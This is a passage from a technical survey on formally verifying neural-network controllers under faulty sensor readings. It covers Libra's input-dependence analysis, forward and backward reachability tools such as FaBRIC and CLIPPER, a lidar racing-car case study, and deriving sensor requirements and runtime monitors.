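Libra analyses classifiers, whose decisions can stay exactly the same when an input changes. A cruise controller that outputs an acceleration would usually change its output slightly, so an engineer would need to set a limit on how much the output may change rather than require it to stay the same. Failed cameras are even harder to handle because each affects thousands of inputs. Libra can't cut along those inputs, so every box would have to include their full ranges.

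### What the experiments covered

Urban and colleagues tested Libra on networks with 17 to 23 inputs that classify people from tables of personal data. The largest experiment used census data to predict income, with sex as the chosen input and a time limit of 13 hours on a 12-core machine. The table shows how much of the examined region Libra finished. Each entry is the best coverage from any of three forward methods.

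| Region examined, as a share of the input space | 20 neurons | 80 neurons | 320 neurons | 1,280 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.9% in 1.5 hours | 61.4% in 10.4 hours | 24.3% in 9.7 hours | No result |
| 8.3% | 100% in 18 minutes | 95.5%, stopped at 13 hours | 88.3% in 1.6 hours | 83.3% in 7.2 hours |
| 1.04% | 100% in 5 minutes | 99.3% in 4 minutes | 98.2% in 21 minutes | 98.7% in 3.5 hours |
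| 0.009% | 100% in 3 minutes | 99.96% in 3 minutes | 99.94% in 4 minutes | 99.95% in 25 minutes |

Urban and Miné say that Libra needed about three hours for a fraction of the largest network's input space. Libra handled that network well only on small parts of the space, so the fraction was probably around 1%.

These results are also weaker evidence for combining the two analyses than they first appear. In all the runs shown for the networks with 320 and 1,280 neurons, the forward pass left no boxes for the backward analysis, because it either found that only one decision was possible in a box or excluded the box. On the smallest network, the backward analysis handled 3,481 of the 15,445 boxes that Libra finished over the whole input space. The combination has therefore worked on small networks, but the results for large ones come from forward analysis with input splitting.

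A more precise forward pass can greatly reduce the amount of backward analysis needed. On a 20-neuron network that screens credit applications, Urban and colleagues set U to 4 and removed the minimum box size. With plain intervals, 15,446 boxes needed backward analysis and the run took more than six hours. With DeepPoly, a form of linear relaxation, only 425 boxes did, and the run took 17 minutes. Both runs covered the whole input space.

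No single forward method is always the most precise, so some tools combine them. Urban gives an example from aircraft collision avoidance in which a network should always score "clear of conflict" higher than "strong turn". The score for "clear of conflict" is at least 1. DeepPoly gives an upper bound of 1.08 for "strong turn", which is too high to prove the property, while a symbolic method gives 0.75. A 2021 method that runs both and exchanges bounds between them lowers this to 0.42.

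Another experiment tested whether Libra could detect a dependence on age that the researchers had deliberately put into the training data. They trained eight networks on credit data in which age never affected the outcome, and eight on data biased against older people who requested large loans. For large loans, the median share of the input space where age affected the network's output was 6.7% for the first eight networks and 23.4% for those trained on biased data. These shares may be somewhat too high, because Libra estimates them by drawing a box around each affected region.

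The 6.7% is relevant to sensors because the networks learned to depend on an input in some parts of the input range even though it made no difference anywhere in the training data. Training a network on examples where a sensor's reading doesn't matter therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will ignore that sensor, so someone has to check the trained network.

### Partial coverage as a result

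When Libra runs out of time, it still reports which boxes it finished, where the decision depends on the chosen input, and which boxes it excluded. An ordinary verifier usually returns no answer in that case. Urban and colleagues prove that if Libra finds no dependence in the finished boxes, none exists there. The proof assumes exact real arithmetic, and they note that floating-point numbers would require different abstract domains.

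A longer analysis can cover more of the input space. In another test on the credit-screening network, Libra with DeepPoly covered 70% of the space in about three minutes with U = 4 and L = 0.5, and all of it in 35 minutes with U = 10 and L = 0.25. Urban and colleagues suggest using methods with probabilistic guarantees for any boxes that remain.

These percentages measure volume by default, like the share of the sensor range that a preimage fills, but a user can supply a different distribution. If the credit amount in the small example were a distance reading, a sensor stuck at its maximum would put every input in the excluded quarter, and the 75% coverage would not help. For faulty sensors, whether the finished boxes include the readings in the fault model matters more than the coverage percentage.

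### Alternating refinement

Libra runs its forward pass and then its backward pass. The two passes can also alternate, each narrowing the ranges that the other starts from. The backward pass assumes that the dangerous output occurs and works out what this implies for the ranges of the neurons and inputs.

Suppose the braking network receives a distance reading in [0, 0.5] and a speed reading in [0, 1], and an engineer wants to know which of these readings leave the brakes off. The dangerous output is y ≤ 0, which means h₁ ≤ h₂ because y = h₁ − h₂.

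Plain intervals are enough for the calculation. The sum v + d − 1 is at most 0.5, so h₂ is at most 0.5, and so is h₁. Therefore v − d + 0.2 ≤ 0.5, so v ≤ d + 0.3. Because d is at most 0.5, the speed reading v can't exceed 0.8. The next round repeats the calculation with 0.8 as the new upper limit on v.

| Round | Upper bound on h₂, and so on h₁ | What this implies | Range of d | Range of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
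| Start | – | – | [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] |
| 1 | 0.5 | v ≤ d + 0.3 | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.8] |
| 2 | 0.3 | v ≤ d + 0.1 | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.6] |
| 3 | 0.1 | v ≤ d − 0.1 | [0.1, 0.5] | [0, 0.4] |
| 4 | 0 | v ≤ d − 0.2 | [0.2, 0.5] | [0, 0.3] |

By the fourth round, v + d − 1 is always negative, so the second neuron is inactive. A fifth round changes nothing. The final box contains every dangerous reading in the original box and has 18% of its area. The dangerous readings fill only half of the final box, but no smaller box would contain them all.

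If the ranges become empty, the dangerous output is impossible. This happens for the distance sensor with a bias of at most 0.05, where d lies in [0, 0.45] and v in [0.3, 0.6]. A single forward pass with intervals couldn't prove that the system always brakes. If we assume y ≤ 0, the first round leaves only the point d = 0.45, v = 0.3. At that point, the next forward pass gives y = 0.05, which contradicts the assumption. This proves that the system always brakes, without a triangle relaxation or a split.

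### Refinement in a deep network

In *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) applied alternating refinement to Decima, a graph neural network that decides the order in which a computing cluster runs its jobs. A graph neural network takes a set of connected items as input and passes information along the connections. Decima typically has more than 100 layers when written out as an ordinary layered network. Forward analysis works poorly at this depth because the error in its bounds can grow exponentially from layer to layer.

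The method works backward one layer at a time. For each neuron, it solves two linear programs to find the lowest and highest values compatible with the bad output. Undecided neurons still need a relaxation. However, the narrower bounds can fix a neuron's mode, and the next forward pass can then treat that neuron exactly, as happened with h₂ in the braking example.

In a small network from the paper, the forward pass shows that one hidden neuron always lies between −0.1 and 1. The bad output would require that neuron to lie between −7.5 and −1.5. These ranges don't overlap, so the bad output can't occur, which completes the proof. Wu and colleagues stop refining when a round fixes no further modes, usually within six rounds. If the question is still open, they pass the tightened bounds to an exact solver, which then has fewer cases to search.

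INVPROP similarly uses the output constraint to tighten hidden bounds, but it doesn't need a linear-programming solver and it also narrows the input ranges. Wu and colleagues leave the input ranges unchanged. Their method can prove that a bad output is impossible or find a counterexample, but unlike the braking calculation, it doesn't describe the set of dangerous readings.

Wu and colleagues mainly checked whether the scheduler Decima is strategy-proof, meaning that users can't get their jobs run earlier by overstating what the jobs need. The input set lets a user report any duration between the true value x and αx, where α is greater than 1. A sensor with an unknown gain between 1 and α would produce the same range. They proved that Decima resists such false reports in many cases, but also found cases where it doesn't.

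Each proof starts from a particular set of jobs and lets a few of their features vary. Wu and colleagues say the method could in theory handle global properties, but leave this for future work because of practical difficulties. The paper therefore shows that refinement can help with deep networks, but not that it can cover a whole input range.

A rule can also forbid several outputs. If the scheduler must not choose any of three jobs, a direct approach needs a separate analysis for each. Wu and colleagues save time by first analysing one artificial job whose internal values cover those of all three. If the proof fails, they remove one job from the group, check it separately and try again with the rest. This works because Decima scores every job with the same small network. A perception system that applies one network to each detected object might allow the same shortcut.

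### Why refinement still needs splitting

Alternating refinement makes no progress on the braking network if it starts from the whole sensor range. With d and v both in [0, 1], h₂ can be as large as 1. The assumption y ≤ 0 then implies only that v ≤ d + 0.8, which doesn't narrow the range of either input.

Cutting the distance range at 0.5 solves this. The lower half shrinks to the small box from the table, but the upper half can't shrink because it has dangerous readings along all its edges. Together, the two boxes cover 59% of the sensor range, compared with 80% for the best single box and 48% for the dangerous readings. The analysis proves that every reading outside the two boxes is safe, meaning the system brakes there.

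One well-placed cut is enough here because the network has only two inputs. With 30 inputs, cutting each once would produce more than a billion boxes, so a tool has to choose its cuts carefully and may still leave some boxes unfinished, as Libra does.

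## Faulty readings in a control loop over time

A single wrong output may do no harm. If a car's distance sensor fails for a tenth of a second, the car misses one chance to brake but can brake at the next. If the fault lasts, the car gets closer to the obstacle with every missed chance. A proof about the network alone covers one moment, so an engineer who wants to rule out a collision has to analyze the whole control loop over time.

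### The loop with a faulty sensor

Let x(t) be the true state at step t, r(t) the reading and u the network's command. The loop is then

x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(r(t))), with r(t) in R(x(t)).

F describes the physical system, and R(x) contains the readings that the fault model allows when the true state is x. For a perfect sensor, R(x) contains only x.

The braking example becomes a loop that updates the true distance d and the true speed v at each step. The distance falls by 0.1v. The speed then falls by 0.1 if the network triggers the brakes, and otherwise stays the same. The car hits the obstacle when d reaches 0.

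A car with healthy sensors that starts at d = 0.4 and v = 0.5 brakes at every step and stops after five steps, at a distance of 0.25. If the distance sensor is stuck at 1, the car never brakes and hits the obstacle at the eighth step.

### Forward reachable sets and why their errors grow

Forward analysis of a loop begins with a set of starting states, computes a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats. If none of these reachable sets contains a dangerous state, the system is safe for the number of steps computed. When the sensor can fail, the tool has to pass every reading in R(x) through the network at each step.

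Each step starts from the previous step's over-approximation, so errors compound. Suppose a position x lies in [−1, 1] and the controller moves it by −0.5x. The next position is 0.5x, so the true range halves. A tool that stores the position and the movement as separate intervals adds [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] and gets [−1.5, 1.5], which is the dependency problem again. After five steps, the computed range is about [−7.6, 7.6], while the true range is about [−0.03, 0.03].

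The shape of the stored set causes errors too. Suppose the dynamics rotate a square by 45 degrees per step, and the tool encloses the result in an upright box, which doubles the area each time. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the computed box has 256 times its area. Researchers call this the wrapping effect.

A tool can reduce both errors by treating several steps as one problem, which preserves the connection between the position and the command. This is called symbolic reachability. Concrete reachability instead stores a new box after every step. Symbolic reachability is more precise, but each problem is larger and takes longer to solve.

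### States that may reach danger and states that must reach the goal

Backward analysis of a loop starts from a target set and computes the earlier states that lead to it. With a faulty sensor or an outside disturbance, one state can have several possible successors, so "lead to" can mean two things. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, distinguish them as follows:

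- The may set contains the states from which at least one possible course of events ends in the target.
- The must set contains the states from which every possible course of events ends in the target.

To prove that a system avoids danger, an engineer needs the may set of the dangerous states or an over-approximation of it. Proving that the system reaches a goal requires the must set of the goal or an under-approximation of it.

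Suppose the distance sensor in the braking loop can deliver any value at every step, so the fault can switch the brakes on or off. A car with a speed of 0.5 may hit the obstacle within eight steps if d is at most 0.4, because it covers 0.05 per step without braking. It must hit the obstacle if d is at most 0.15, the distance it covers even when it brakes at every step. If d is between 0.15 and 0.4, the outcome depends on the readings.

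If the goal is to stop before the obstacle, the must set contains no state in which the car is moving, because a sensor stuck at 1 never triggers the brakes. To prove that the car will stop, the engineer has to limit the fault, for example by limiting how long it lasts.

### A collision problem that only backward analysis settles

Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, describe a robot that moves in a plane towards a square obstacle. A network with two hidden layers of ten neurons receives the robot's position and outputs a velocity. They trained the network on 100,000 examples from a formula that steers the robot around the obstacle.

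If all the starting positions lie above the centre line, the robot passes above the obstacle, and forward analysis computes tight reachable sets that avoid it. If the starting positions lie on both sides of the line, some paths go above the obstacle and others below. The forward tool stores each reachable set as one box, so the box must cover both the upper and lower paths and therefore contains the obstacle. The proof then fails even though no path reaches the obstacle. Splitting the starting set would help only if the cut followed the boundary between the two groups exactly, because any piece that crosses the boundary has the same problem.

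Backward analysis starts at the obstacle and computes the positions from which the network would steer the robot into it. None of the sets computed over nine one-second steps overlapped the starting set, which proves that the robot is safe for those nine seconds. The calculation took 2.35 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for the inconclusive forward analysis.

Each backward step has three stages:

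1. Ignore the network, and use only the limits on the robot's velocity to find a box of positions from which it could reach the target in one step.
2. Run a forward analysis of the network over this box to get linear bounds on its command.
3. Solve linear programs to find the smallest box of positions that is compatible with both the bounds and the target.

The method combines backward analysis of the motion with forward analysis of the network, without inverting the network. Urban and Miné suggested a similar combination, although they were writing about the model's inputs.

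Errors also accumulate when the boxes are computed backward from the target. In a test on a simpler system, in which the network controls an object's acceleration, the last box computed had about 23 times the area of the tightest correct one. Rober and colleagues then required every state to pass through all the later boxes on its way to the target. This reduced the ratio to 3.7 and raised the running time from 1.3 to 3.4 seconds.

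They also retrained the robot's network with a deliberate error that steered the robot into the obstacle within six seconds. The fifth and sixth backward sets then overlapped the starting set, so the tool correctly gave no proof.

Backward analysis requires a limit on the states the system can be in. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) extend the method to nonlinear systems and point out that a very fast vehicle could reach the target from very far away. The user therefore specifies an operating region that contains all possible earlier states. This limit is justified for the true speed, because physics constrains it, but a faulty sensor may report a speed outside the region.

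In these experiments, the network receives the true position. An engineer could account for a position error of up to e by running the second stage over a box that is larger by e on every side and adding the error as an unknown in the third stage. The programs would still be linear, but the backward sets would grow. With a large enough error, these sets might reach the starting set, because a robot below the centre line could steer as if it were above it.

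### FaBRIC

FaBRIC, a method from Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, divides the steps to verify between forward and backward analysis. It computes F steps forward from the starting states and B steps backward from the target, where F + B is the total number of steps.

To prove that the system avoids danger, FaBRIC checks that no forward set contains a dangerous state. It also checks that the last forward set shares no state with the may sets for up to B steps. To prove that the system reaches its goal, FaBRIC checks that the last forward set lies entirely inside the must set.

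In the braking loop, three steps with working sensors take the car from d = 0.4, v = 0.5 to d = 0.28, v = 0.2. At a speed of 0.2, a car cannot hit the obstacle within two steps if d is above 0.04, whatever its sensor reports. The car is therefore safe for all five steps even if the sensor fails after the third.

FaBRIC over-approximates the may set with a box, which it finds by solving mixed-integer programs for the lowest and highest possible value of each state variable. It starts with the whole operating region, then repeats the calculation within each resulting box until the volume shrinks by less than about 1%. On a model of an aircraft's attitude, the final boxes had less than 1/2,900 of the volume that an earlier tool produced and took less time to compute.

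Under-approximating the must set is harder. The most successful of three variants samples states from the outer box, keeps those that certainly lead to the target, and proposes a box among them. A forward analysis then has to prove that the whole box leads to the target, so the result's correctness doesn't depend on the samples. On the aircraft model, five steps took about an hour and a half.

Akinwande and colleagues compared FaBRIC with forward analysis alone on three systems, each with a small, a medium and a large network. The table shows the times for the large networks.

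| System | State variables | Steps forward + backward | Forward analysis alone | FaBRIC, goal | FaBRIC, danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart (TORA) | 4 | 15 + 5 | 3.3 seconds | 16.7 seconds | 8.9 seconds |
| Simplified car (unicycle) | 4 | 47 + 3 | 2,928 seconds | 385 seconds | 409 seconds |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 8 + 2 | 7,223 seconds | 10,659 seconds | 4,182 seconds |

FaBRIC was slower on the cart, where forward analysis was already easy. On the unicycle, it was between 4.4 and 7.6 times faster for each property. On the aircraft, it was about 1.7 times faster at checking that the aircraft avoided danger, but slower at checking that it reached the goal.

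These ratios overstate FaBRIC's relative speed, because one forward run checks both properties while FaBRIC needs a separate run for each. Counting both runs, FaBRIC was 2.2 to 3.7 times faster than the forward run on the unicycle but took about twice as long on the aircraft. Akinwande and colleagues chose how many forward and backward steps to use by hand, so a better split might improve the results.

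### Why a disturbance is not a sensor fault

In FaBRIC's model, the next state is x + (f(x) + u(x) + ε)δ, where f describes the system's own motion, δ is the step length and ε is any disturbance, such as a gust of wind, from a given set. The command u(x) depends on the true state, so a FaBRIC proof assumes perfect readings however large the disturbance is.

An engineer could try to express a sensor fault as a disturbance. If the reading is x + e instead of x, the command changes from u(x) to u(x + e), so adding a disturbance ε = u(x + e) − u(x) to the original command has the same effect as the fault. If the network's output changes by at most L times any change in its input, the size of ε is at most L times the size of e.

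The resulting proof would be sound, but it would allow the largest ε in every state, including states where the fault hardly affects the command. For a stuck sensor, ε might have to cover the full range of commands, so the analysis would treat the network as if it could output almost anything. Changing the model so that the network receives r instead of x avoids this imprecision.

CLIPPER, a newer forward tool presented in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), could make that change easier. It writes the whole loop as one calculation, with a copy of the network and the dynamics for every time step. It then applies branch and bound to that calculation and can cut the range of a state variable at any step, not just at the start.

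CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 problems from the 2025 closed-loop competition. It proved six of the eight specifications that hold and computed the reachable sets for the other four problems. It failed on a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a docking spacecraft with four. The proofs concern versions of the systems that move in discrete steps, so they don't automatically apply to continuous motion.

FaBRIC was faster than OvertPoly, the forward method it builds on, but in CLIPPER's tests other tools beat OvertPoly by a much wider margin. On the unicycle, OvertPoly took 3,941 seconds, CLIPPER took 79, and CORA, an established forward tool, took 13. FaBRIC trained its own controllers, so the times in the two papers are not directly comparable. Backward sets might also speed up the faster tools, but neither paper tests this.

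CLIPPER's disturbance also enters the dynamics, and its network receives the true state. Sensor errors look easy to include, because the calculation needs only one extra addition before each copy of the network. A constant bias would add far fewer unknowns than independent errors at each time step, as it does for a network that reads a sensor's recent history.

### Controllers that act on a wrong estimate

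In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) add the error to the controller's input, where a sensor fault would occur. In their framework, RoVer-CoRe, the controller receives x + e while the system moves according to the true state x. The error e can take any value within stated bounds and can change at every moment.

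Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives every state a value V, the smallest distance to failure that the system would reach within a chosen time under the worst possible errors. If V is positive, none of these errors can make the system fail within that time. If V is zero or less, some sequence of errors leads to failure, provided the calculation is exact. The states with V at or below zero are therefore the may set of the failure states.

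The calculation runs backward in time from the end of the period, when V is the current distance to failure. At each earlier moment, the solver uses the error that would reduce V fastest.

Finding that error is easy for a controller with a simple formula. For a neural network, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound the commands the network can give for all estimates within the error bounds, then assume the worst command in that range. This is again a forward analysis of the network inside a backward analysis of the loop. The computed unsafe set can be larger than the true one, but the states outside it are still safe.

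Lin and colleagues' first test involves an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a short formula calculates a steering command from them. The researchers measured the network's errors on simulated images and chose bounds that cover a given share of those errors. They proved that an aircraft starting on the centreline stays on the runway when the bounds cover up to 99.68% of the errors. Each calculation took at most two seconds on a graphics processor.

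When they raised the coverage to 99.7%, they could no longer prove the same controller safe. They repeated the calculation for other settings of the steering formula and found some that remain safe at this coverage. They also found two ways a controller can fail. If it reacts too strongly to the sideways position, it over-corrects and the aircraft leaves the runway. If it relies too heavily on the heading, the aircraft can drift sideways even though the estimates indicate that it is aligned.

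The proof doesn't cover the 0.32% of errors that fall outside the bounds. If the camera delivered ten images per second, a 20-second run would contain 200 images, and about 0.6 of them on average would have such an error. One such error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer rule that out. The bounds also come from a set of test images, so errors from a damaged or blinded camera could easily exceed them.

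RoVer-CoRe is more precise than tools that propagate sets of simple shapes. Lin and colleagues compared it with one of these, NNV 2.0, on a rover whose position estimate could be wrong by 0.5 metres in each direction and heading estimate by 0.1 radians. Over half a second, NNV's unsafe set was 1.9 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's. At 2.5 seconds, it was 3.2 times as large because of the wrapping effect. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and RoVer-CoRe took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor.

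This precision requires a grid over all the state variables. With 100 points per variable, the grid has a million points for three variables and a trillion for six. At this resolution, the method is practical for a taxiing aircraft but not for the six-variable aircraft that FaBRIC handled. The guarantee also depends on the numerical accuracy of the grid solver.

### Missing lidar returns on a racing car

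In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) compared proofs with the behaviour of a real vehicle whose sensor sometimes failed. Their small racing car, an F1/10, drove between the walls of a square track at up to about 2.4 metres per second. A network steered it using only lidar. A typical scan from the car's lidar has 1,081 rays, but the networks they tried to verify used 21, 41 or 61.

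The specification required the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, from any starting point in a 20-centimetre range. The verification tool, Verisig, succeeded for seven of the 12 networks with 21 rays. With 41 rays, it came close for one of two networks, finishing 98 of the 100 segments of the starting range. It finished neither of the two networks with 61 rays.

The networks accounted for only about 10% of the verification time. Most of the rest went into the model of the car and the lidar. A small uncertainty in the car's position can change which wall a ray hits, and the tool has to follow each possibility separately.

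In the lidar model, every ray returns correctly. On the real track, reflective surfaces deflected some rays, and the lidar then reported no obstacle in that direction. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), which studies the same car, treats these false gaps as adversarial noise.

Ivanov and colleagues ran each of the 12 controllers ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them exposed. The table shows the number of runs in which the car didn't hit a wall.

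| Controllers | Surfaces covered | Surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

The researchers concluded that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the surfaces are covered. The counts only weakly support this, because controllers without a proof were safe almost as often as those with one. The remaining crashes came from lidar faults that persisted after the surfaces were covered.

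With the surfaces exposed, a proof poorly predicted how an individual controller would perform. Five of the seven verified controllers each completed nine of their ten runs, but one completed only two and another completed none. The training method made a larger difference: controllers trained with TD3 completed 54 of 60 runs, while those trained with DDPG, an older algorithm, completed 22 of 60.

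Verification did give a warning about the two fragile controllers. Verisig had to cut their starting range into pieces of 0.2 centimetres, compared with 0.5 for the other five. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that networks needing smaller pieces may be more sensitive to changes in their input.

A simple fault model reproduced much of what happened on the real track. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five random rays near the turn in simulation, four controllers drove safely in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. The two most robust were TD3 controllers, as on the real track. But the researchers could not train a controller that was robust to these faults, and they left training and verifying one as an open problem.

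Verification with missing rays is difficult because there are 20,349 ways to choose five rays out of 21, and the choice can change at each of the 70 steps in a seven-second run. A tool could cover every choice at once by letting each reading take any value from the true distance to the 5-metre maximum, but this would also include scans in which every ray is missing, and no controller could steer from those.

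### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

A failed proof can help improve a controller, but the action that needs changing may come long before the collision. If a car is already going too fast when it nears an obstacle, changing its last command won't prevent a collision. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) presents ReachECO, which searches for an earlier action to replace.

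ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into boxes and give one fixed command in each. It runs a forward analysis until it finds a box from which the next step may be unsafe. It then looks for a replacement command that keeps the system safe, and if there is none, it moves back one step and tries again. When it finds one, it changes the commands in the affected boxes and leaves the rest of the controller as it was. The forward analysis then resumes from the earliest step that the change affects.

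Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always terminates and that any controller it certifies is safe. They report successful repairs for adaptive cruise control, a docking task and a car in two dimensions. The method doesn't apply directly to an ordinary ReLU network, whose commands vary continuously within a region.

Sensor faults limit what such a repair could achieve. ReachECO assumes that the controller selects its box from the true state. With a faulty sensor, the controller selects the box from the reading, so a new command applies to every true state that can produce that reading. In the braking example, no single command at d = 1 works both when the road is clear and when the sensor is stuck.

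### Persistent and brief faults

Whether a fault is dangerous can depend on how long it lasts. The table shows the braking loop starting from d = 0.4 and v = 0.5, with a distance sensor that sticks at 1 and then recovers.

| Steps with the fault | True distance when the sensor recovers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Stops at 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.3 | Stops at 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.2 | Stops at 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.15 | Hits the obstacle |
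| Permanent | – | Hits the obstacle at step 8 |

The timing of sensor failures matters as well as their number. If the sensor fails at every second step, starting with the first, it fails five times and the car still stops at a distance of 0.1. Five failures in a row cause a collision because the car covers more distance at full speed. A fault model for a control loop therefore has to limit how many steps in a row the sensor can fail, or how often failures can occur.

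A tool that allows any reading in R(x) at every step covers both brief and persistent faults, but it can be too pessimistic about a constant one. Suppose a controller calculates speed from two distance readings taken a tenth of a second apart. A constant bias of 1 metre cancels out in the subtraction. Independent errors of up to 1 metre can change the calculated speed by up to 20 metres per second, and a tool that treats each reading separately has to allow for that error even when the bias is constant.

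To link the faulty readings across time steps, an engineer can add the bias b to the state with the rule b(t+1) = b(t). The reading is then x(t) + b(t), where b keeps the same unknown value. For a fault of limited duration, the engineer can instead add a counter that falls by one at each faulty step, and require fault-free readings once it reaches zero. Either change adds a state variable, which adds little computation for a tool like CLIPPER but multiplies the number of grid points in Hamilton-Jacobi analysis.

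Lin and colleagues calculated how long a system can tolerate a growing error. Their example is a lunar rover whose camera-based position estimates become less accurate in the dark. They assumed that the error grows by up to 0.1 metres per second in each direction, and by 0.02 radians per second in heading, until the rover turns on its headlights. For each state, they computed the longest time the rover can drive in the dark before it might enter a state from which it could collide even with perfect estimates. The rover can save energy by keeping its headlights off until this time runs out.

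Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from every point on the grid, but these missed many of the states that RoVer-CoRe had identified as unsafe. One likely reason is that random errors partly cancel out over time, while the worst case often requires errors that keep pushing in the same direction.

FaBRIC's division into forward and backward steps would also suit brief faults, although FaBRIC does not propose this use. An engineer could run the forward analysis with faulty readings until the sensor recovers, and compute the backward may sets with healthy readings. In the braking loop, a car at v = 0.5 with healthy sensors hits the obstacle only if d is at most 0.15. After four faulty steps, the true distance is at least 0.2, so the forward set contains no dangerous states. After five, it touches them. The backward sets do not depend on the fault, so the engineer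 could compute them once and test faults of different kinds and durations against them.

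## Deriving sensor requirements and checking them during operation

A camera network with millions of parameters is usually too large to verify over a whole sensor range. Engineers can instead analyze the rest of the system, prove which network outputs would keep it safe, and turn the result into a requirement. They can then test the network and its sensors against this requirement before deployment and keep checking that it is met during operation.

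### The requirement in the braking example

Suppose a large camera network supplies the distance reading to the small braking network. The speed reading v is correct, and the true state lies in the expected set, with a distance of at most 0.4 and a speed between 0.3 and 0.6. Backward analysis has shown that the system brakes exactly when the distance reading is below both 0.6 and v + 0.2. At the lowest speed, 0.3, the reading therefore has to be below 0.5 for the system to brake. If the obstacle is at 0.4, the system still brakes as long as the camera network overestimates the distance by less than 0.1.

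The system is therefore certain to brake throughout the expected set if and only if the distance reading exceeds the true distance by less than 0.1. If the reading is 0.1 too long, y can be 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0, in which case the brakes stay off. A reading that is too short never prevents braking, but it could trigger the brakes on a clear road, so the engineer would need a separate requirement to limit that error.

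A single limit on sensor error is easy to test but stricter than necessary in most states. At a true distance of 0.2 and a speed v of 0.5, the system brakes at any reading below 0.6, so it tolerates an error of almost 0.4. The weakest requirement is that the reading stays below the smaller of 0.6 and v + 0.2, because this excludes only the readings that prevent braking.

The requirement can be weaker still if the car only has to avoid a collision, rather than brake at every step. In the braking loop, a car at d = 0.4 and v = 0.5 needs a distance of 0.15 to stop, which leaves 0.25 to spare. Each time the car misses a braking step, it uses up an amount of that distance equal to a tenth of its current speed. The car therefore avoids the obstacle exactly when its speeds at the missed steps add up to less than 2.5.

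### Generating the weakest assumption

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues) automates this calculation for systems with a finite number of states. It divides the system into one part containing the controller and the physical dynamics, which ordinary verification tools can handle, and another containing the sensor and the perception network. If the first part is safe whenever the network's outputs satisfy an assumption A, and those outputs always satisfy A, the whole system is safe.

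Their algorithm finds the weakest A in three steps:

1. It models the controller and dynamics as a set of states with transitions between them, and marks every violation of the safety property as an error.
2. It lets the network output anything at every step, and finds all sequences of outputs that could lead to an error.
3. It removes those sequences. The remaining ones form the weakest assumption.

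The case study uses TaxiNet, the 24-layer Boeing taxiing network. It estimates an aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its heading, and the controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided each estimate into three ranges, which gives nine possible outputs.

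Suppose the aircraft is on the right side of the taxiway and heading further right. Only a left turn keeps it safe, and three of the nine outputs make the controller turn left. Two of these are wrong, because one places the aircraft in the centre and the other reports a straight heading. The requirement allows both, although an ordinary accuracy test would count them as errors.

The assumption stays much smaller than the model it comes from, even with finer ranges:

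| Possible network outputs | States in the controller and dynamics | States in the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 seconds |
| 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 seconds |
| 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 seconds |
| 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 seconds |

The calculation's running time depends on the number of outputs and the complexity of the rest of the system, but not on the size of the network, because the calculation doesn't use the network's internal structure. Increasing the number of outputs from 153 to 303 made it 28 times slower. The result applies only to the simplified model, in which the aircraft moves between a few positions in discrete steps.

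Păsăreanu and colleagues propose checking the assumption during operation because it is infeasible to prove that TaxiNet and its camera always satisfy it. The aircraft's true position isn't available during operation, so a monitor can't compare the estimates with it. The researchers compute a second assumption that refers only to the sequence of estimates. This assumption is stricter because it has to ensure safety for every true position the aircraft might have.

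If the estimates violate this assumption, the monitor aborts. A model checker confirmed that the monitored system never leaves the taxiway or turns too far, but also showed that it would abort often. Using error rates measured on 11,108 images, Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the aircraft taxis for longer, although it rises much more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. Some increase is unavoidable if every step carries a risk of an abort. If that risk is 1% and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one abort in 100 steps is 63%.

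The proof shows that the monitor intervenes before an error. The model includes nothing after an abort, so an engineer still has to prove that what the aircraft does next is safe.

### Perception contracts

The weakest assumption ignores how the actual network behaves, so a real network may have no chance of satisfying it. A perception contract starts from data about the network instead. For each true state x, the contract M gives a set M(x) of estimates that the network may produce. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

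- Conformance means that the network's estimate always lies in M(x), in every state and environment the contract covers.
- Correctness means that the system stays safe even if the network returns any estimate in M(x).

A larger M makes conformance easier and correctness harder. In the braking example, a contract that allows any reading less than 0.1 above the true distance is correct. A sensor with a permitted error of 0.05 conforms to it, and a median voter over three such sensors also conforms when one of them fails.

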